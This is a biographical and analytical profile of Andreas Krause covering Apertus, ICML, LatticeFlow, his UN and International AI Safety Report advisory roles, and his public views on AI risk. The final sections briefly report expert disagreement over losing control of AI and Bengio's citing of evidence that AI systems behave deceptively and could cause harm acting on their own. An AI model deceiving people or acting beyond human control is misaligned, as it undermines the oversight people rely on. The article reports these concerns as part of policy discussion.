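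The initiative's best-known product is Apertus, a language model that EPFL, ETH and CSCS released in September 2025. The larger of its two original versions has 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Many companies release a model's parameters at most, but the Apertus team also published its training code and documented the data, so outsiders can examine how the model was made.

In a Bluesky post, the ETH AI Center (2025) named Krause among six people who had made "pivotal contributions" to the model's success, but did not say what he had contributed. The post is also weak evidence of technical work because the centre was congratulating people who mostly worked with or for it. It separately congratulated the team around the researcher Imanol Schlag, including Ido Hakimi, a fellow of the centre who also worked with Krause on *Learning on the Job*. The initiative's scientific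 leads for advanced language models were Schlag and two EPFL professors, Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi. Krause helped to govern the project that produced Apertus, but there is little basis for calling him one of the model's main developers.

In September 2026, a year after the release, the team arranged for Proton, a Swiss technology company, to offer Apertus 1.5 in its AI assistant, Lumo. Anchisi (2026) reported in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that this would give the researchers direct feedback from everyday use for the first time.

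### Running ICML

Krause has twice helped to run ICML, the conference that later gave the GP-UCB paper its Test of Time award. He was programme co-chair in 2018 with Jennifer Dy of Northeastern University. Programme chairs organise the review of submitted papers and make the final decisions. They recruit area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend which to accept. The 2018 conference received about 2,500 submissions and accepted about a quarter of them. Publication at ICML counts heavily when universities and companies hire machine learning researchers, so programme chairs have some influence over careers.

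He was general chair in 2023, when the conference took place in Honolulu. A general chair oversees the whole event, including workshops, tutorials and local arrangements, while the programme chairs choose the papers. The programme chairs that year were Emma Brunskill, Kyunghyun Cho and Barbara Engelhardt. In response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, they barred text generated by language models unless it was part of a paper's experiments, but let authors use the models to edit their own writing.

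Each post lasted for a single conference. He has served more regularly as an area chair or senior reviewer at ICML and similar conferences, and as an action editor at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, handling the review of individual papers.

### LatticeFlow

Krause also co-founded LatticeFlow, a company that started at ETH in 2020 and sells tools for testing AI systems. The other founders are Martin Vechev, also a computer science professor at ETH, and Petar Tsankov and Pavol Bielik, who had both done research in Vechev's group.

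LatticeFlow looks for faults in models and in the data that developers use to train and test them. A high average score can hide serious faults. Suppose 5% of the images a system must classify are dark, and it gets half of those wrong. These errors lower its overall accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, which a developer might accept, though the system is close to useless at night. A test has to find the group of inputs on which the errors are concentrated. Mistakes in the data can cause similar trouble, and one of the company's published case studies is about finding anomalies in a collection of recorded speech commands.

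LatticeFlow has since moved into checking whether models comply with regulations. In October 2024, researchers from the company, ETH and INSAIT released COMPL-AI, a set of tests for language models based on the EU AI Act. The Act sets out broad requirements, such as robustness, that engineers cannot measure directly. COMPL-AI translates them into technical requirements and matches these with benchmarks. To check robustness, for instance, a tester can slightly reword a question and see whether the model still answers correctly.

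The researchers tried the tests on 12 language models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found gaps in the available benchmarks, so some of the Act's requirements were hard to test well. A good score is therefore useful evidence about a model, but it doesn't establish that the model complies with the law. Turning legal language into tests also takes judgement, and a regulator or court might read the same requirement differently. Krause's three co-founders co-wrote the COMPL-AI paper, but he did not.

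As a co-founder of LatticeFlow, Krause has a commercial interest in AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are reliable, safe and lawful. Rules that require companies to test their models would probably bring it more customers. The company linked his public work to its business in late 2023, when it announced his UN appointment and described its mission as in line with President Biden's new executive order on AI. His interest in reliable AI long predates the company, going back at least to the work on SafeOpt in 2015, so there is no particular reason to think the business explains his views. His commercial interest is still relevant when he advises governments on regulating AI.

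## Advice to the United Nations and the International AI Safety Report, and his public views

Krause has had a role in two international reports on AI, one for the United Nations (UN) and one commissioned by a group of governments. Both roles appear to have ended, although biographies often still describe the second as current.

### The UN advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. GZERO's *The UN takes on AI* reported that the body had 38 members, with James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, then Spain's official in charge of AI, as co-chairs. ELLIS (2023) reported Krause's appointment on 29 October.

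The members came from a wide range of professions. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 people, including a minister from the United Arab Emirates, a Franciscan who teaches ethics, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk. Krause was one of several computer science professors. All members served in a personal capacity, so he did not represent ETH or Switzerland.

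The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its main criticism of existing efforts to govern AI was that they leave out most of the world. The members compared seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

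They made seven recommendations. The first was an independent scientific panel, modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would publish a yearly report on what AI can do, its risks, and where scientists agree or need more research. Governments would discuss the findings with companies and civil society groups at a policy dialogue twice a year.

The members also wanted an exchange where standards bodies could compare their work and keep a shared register of definitions. The main bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by the middle of 2024, up from three in 2018, but still had not agreed on the meaning of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The members also recommended a training network, a global fund and a data framework to help countries that lack the means to develop or use AI themselves. Their last recommendation was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to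 coordinate the rest. They discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one.

Two of the seven proposals have become working institutions. In the Global Digital Compact, agreed at a UN summit in September 2024, governments committed to a scientific panel, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025, according to the UN. *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, published by IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, traces the idea to the advisory body. It is hard to tell how much difference the final report made, because it came out in the same month as the compact, and governments must have been negotiating the compact while the advisory body was still at work.

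The panel has 40 members, whose terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). The first policy dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next will be in New York in May 2027, ten months later, although the advisory body wanted the meetings to be held twice a year.

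Krause does not sit on the scientific panel. The UN's *Panel Members* lists two other ETH Zurich professors: Mennatallah El-Assady, who works on interactive visualisation, and Bernhard Schölkopf, Krause's co-author on causal questions. Krause's absence is weak evidence of his standing, because none of the 39 people on the advisory body's list is on the panel. Guterres issued an open call for candidates, and ELLIS (2026) reported more than 2,600 applications.

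The final report is also not good evidence of Krause's own views. The members called it a majority consensus and affirmed their broad agreement with it, but nobody had to endorse every point, and who argued for what is not public.

### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is a separate project. Governments agreed to commission the report, as a shared account of the science, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It summarises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) and on ways to reduce those risks, but it does not recommend particular policies.

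Bengio and a group of writers produce the text. A separate panel of experts, nominated by governments and international organisations, advises the writers. Krause was one of the senior advisers, who are outside researchers that review drafts. They can point out errors and omissions, but they don't control what the writers do with their comments.

Krause is listed as a senior adviser in the interim report of May 2024 and the first full report of January 2025. The interim report is also on a preprint server with a date of December 2024, so citations with that date refer to the same report. He is not listed as a senior adviser in the two shorter updates of October and November 2025 or the second full report of February 2026. He can therefore be described as a senior adviser to the first edition, but this evidence does not support calling him a current one.

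The safety report has a disclaimer similar to the UN one, that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser. This matters most for severe risks. The January 2025 edition records wide disagreement among experts about whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems, from those who consider this implausible to those who consider it likely. An adviser could have held any of these positions and still thought the summary fair.

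### Reliability, explanation and fairness

Krause gives his fullest public account of trustworthy AI in an ETH Board interview, *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*. The interview is undated, but the ETH Board introduces him as the 2021 recipient of the Rössler Prize, so it is probably from that year, before ChatGPT was released.

His central claim was that one can judge an AI system's trustworthiness only for a specific application. A medical system or a self-driving car needs far more reliable methods than a film recommendation engine, whose mistakes do little harm, and the problems in medicine do not carry over directly to law or insurance. If he is right, a general certificate of trustworthiness would be of little use. His view is harder to apply to the language models that have become common since, because their developers cannot foresee all their uses. No statement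 from Krause on how to deal with that has come to light.

He also wanted learning systems to avoid mistakes that people would not expect. He gave the example of a sticker on a road sign, which can make an image recognition system misread the sign but would not confuse a human driver. He described robustness to such changes as an active research topic.

He did not think it essential to understand precisely how a system reached a decision, since nobody knows exactly which processes in the brain produce a human decision either. People can still explain their decisions, and he wanted learning systems to have a similar ability. But people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they did something, and a system that imitates this could be convincing and wrong. For road signs, he suggested that a researcher would try to find out whether the model had relied on the background of the picture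 instead of the sign. This is a better approach because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

Krause regarded fairness as a question that computer scientists cannot settle alone. For example, a bank might want its lending model to produce equal approval rates for two groups of applicants, or equal error rates, but if the groups differ in how often they repay, it generally can't have both. Someone has to decide which matters more, and more programming skill won't help with that decision. Krause concluded that work on such systems requires several disciplines. He repeated the point in 2023, arguing for research across disciplines to show how AI can benefit people, with health care as his example.

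Asked in the 2021 interview what "European values" meant for AI, Krause mentioned privacy, reliability, fairness and transparency. He said that Europe could only shape the technology according to its values if it took a leading role in developing it. This is an argument for funding research as much as a view about ethics, and Krause helps to run the kind of institution that would receive the money. The argument could still be right, because a region that buys all its models from abroad can regulate how companies use them but has less say in how developers build them.

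### Formal guarantees

Krause's statements about guarantees come mostly from his talks and are narrower than his general remarks about reliability. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 talk at the AI and statistics conference AISTATS, he called exploration potentially dangerous because it means trying actions with unknown consequences. Most earlier researchers had avoided the problem by letting their systems explore only in simulation.

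He gave a similar seminar for Secondmind, an AI company, on 27 August 2020 (Stojic, 2020, *Seminar*). According to the abstract in Secondmind's *Safe and efficient exploration in reinforcement learning*, his group's methods are guaranteed "under some regularity conditions" to be "both safe and complete", where complete means that they eventually find the best solution they can reach. Krause attached the same condition to safe Bayesian optimisation in an undated abstract, *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

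The condition matters because critics of SafeOpt object mainly to assumptions that users cannot check in practice. Krause does acknowledge that the guarantees depend on assumptions, though a short abstract gives little idea of how demanding they are. All these talks are about machines such as robots, where an engineer can write down what counts as unsafe. He has made no known statement on whether anyone could give comparable guarantees for large language models, whose possible harms are much harder to define.

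### The 2023 pause letter

Krause's most direct comments on AI policy were about an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Kahn (2023) covered the letter on 29 March 2023 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Krause and Alexander Ilic, the executive director of the ETH AI Center, responded to the letter in an ETH News interview, *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*. The interview is undated but must be from 29 March or soon after.

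Krause doubted that anyone could enforce a pause, because the commercial and strategic interests behind the technology were too large. He also thought it was hard to specify what to restrict without distorting competition and holding back useful applications. He worried most that laboratories would carry on in secret. Development had been largely open, and secrecy would prevent outsiders from finding out what data a model had learned from or what biases the data contained.

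The enforcement argument is reasonable, but it depends on how easy it is to hide a large training run. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause, and its supporters could reply that training a model beyond GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies had and would find hard to conceal. The transparency argument is weaker because secrecy was already growing without a pause. OpenAI had released GPT-4 without describing its training data, and Krause acknowledged in the interview that there were signs of this trend. A pause might have made it worse, but competition between companies was enough to cause it.

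Instead of a pause, he proposed fundamental research towards a safer generation of AI, and said that research at the ETH AI Center was open and transparent. His later role in governing the project behind Apertus, which published its training code and documented its data, fits this support for openness. But someone can support open research without believing that developers should release the parameters of every powerful model, since they cannot take back a model once others have copied it. In the same interview Krause called misinformation from generative models a real risk, and openly released models make that risk harder to control. He has no known public statement on where openness should stop.

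It was Ilic who answered the question about an independent body to review AI development, saying that testing and certification are important but should not displace research on new models. Krause has no known statement on whether governments should require independent tests, a notable gap because he co-founded LatticeFlow, which sells such tests.

### Severe and long-term risks

In 2021 Krause said that AI was still very far from the human ability to transfer knowledge between fields and quickly solve very different kinds of problems. He was more concerned about people using existing technology blindly or abusing it, and about unreliable or discriminatory systems. He didn't want fear to guide the response. Models that handle many unrelated tasks have since become common, so his first remark is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

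Krause's clearest known comment on the more extreme risks is in his 2023 interview with ETH News, which asked whether fears about AI taking jobs, or even automating people away, were exaggerated. He expected AI to change working life permanently, and said new jobs are always harder to imagine than the ones that might disappear. He was annoyed that people were mixing serious risks, such as misinformation, with "science fiction – our world being taken over by machines". He thought this made an informed discussion of the actual risks difficult.

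He gave no technical argument for putting takeover in the second category, which is understandable in a short interview. Many researchers agreed with him at the time, and public attention is limited. But the UN's scientific panel has since said that if governments wait until a risk is well established, they may lose their chance to prevent the harm. When the panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026, Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable ones would not cause catastrophic harm, including by acting on their own.

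Krause became a senior adviser to Bengio's safety report after making the science fiction remark, and reviewing its drafts would have exposed him to the case for taking loss of control seriously. Since then, he is not known to have repeated or withdrawn the remark, or to have commented on the use of AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, which the report also covers.
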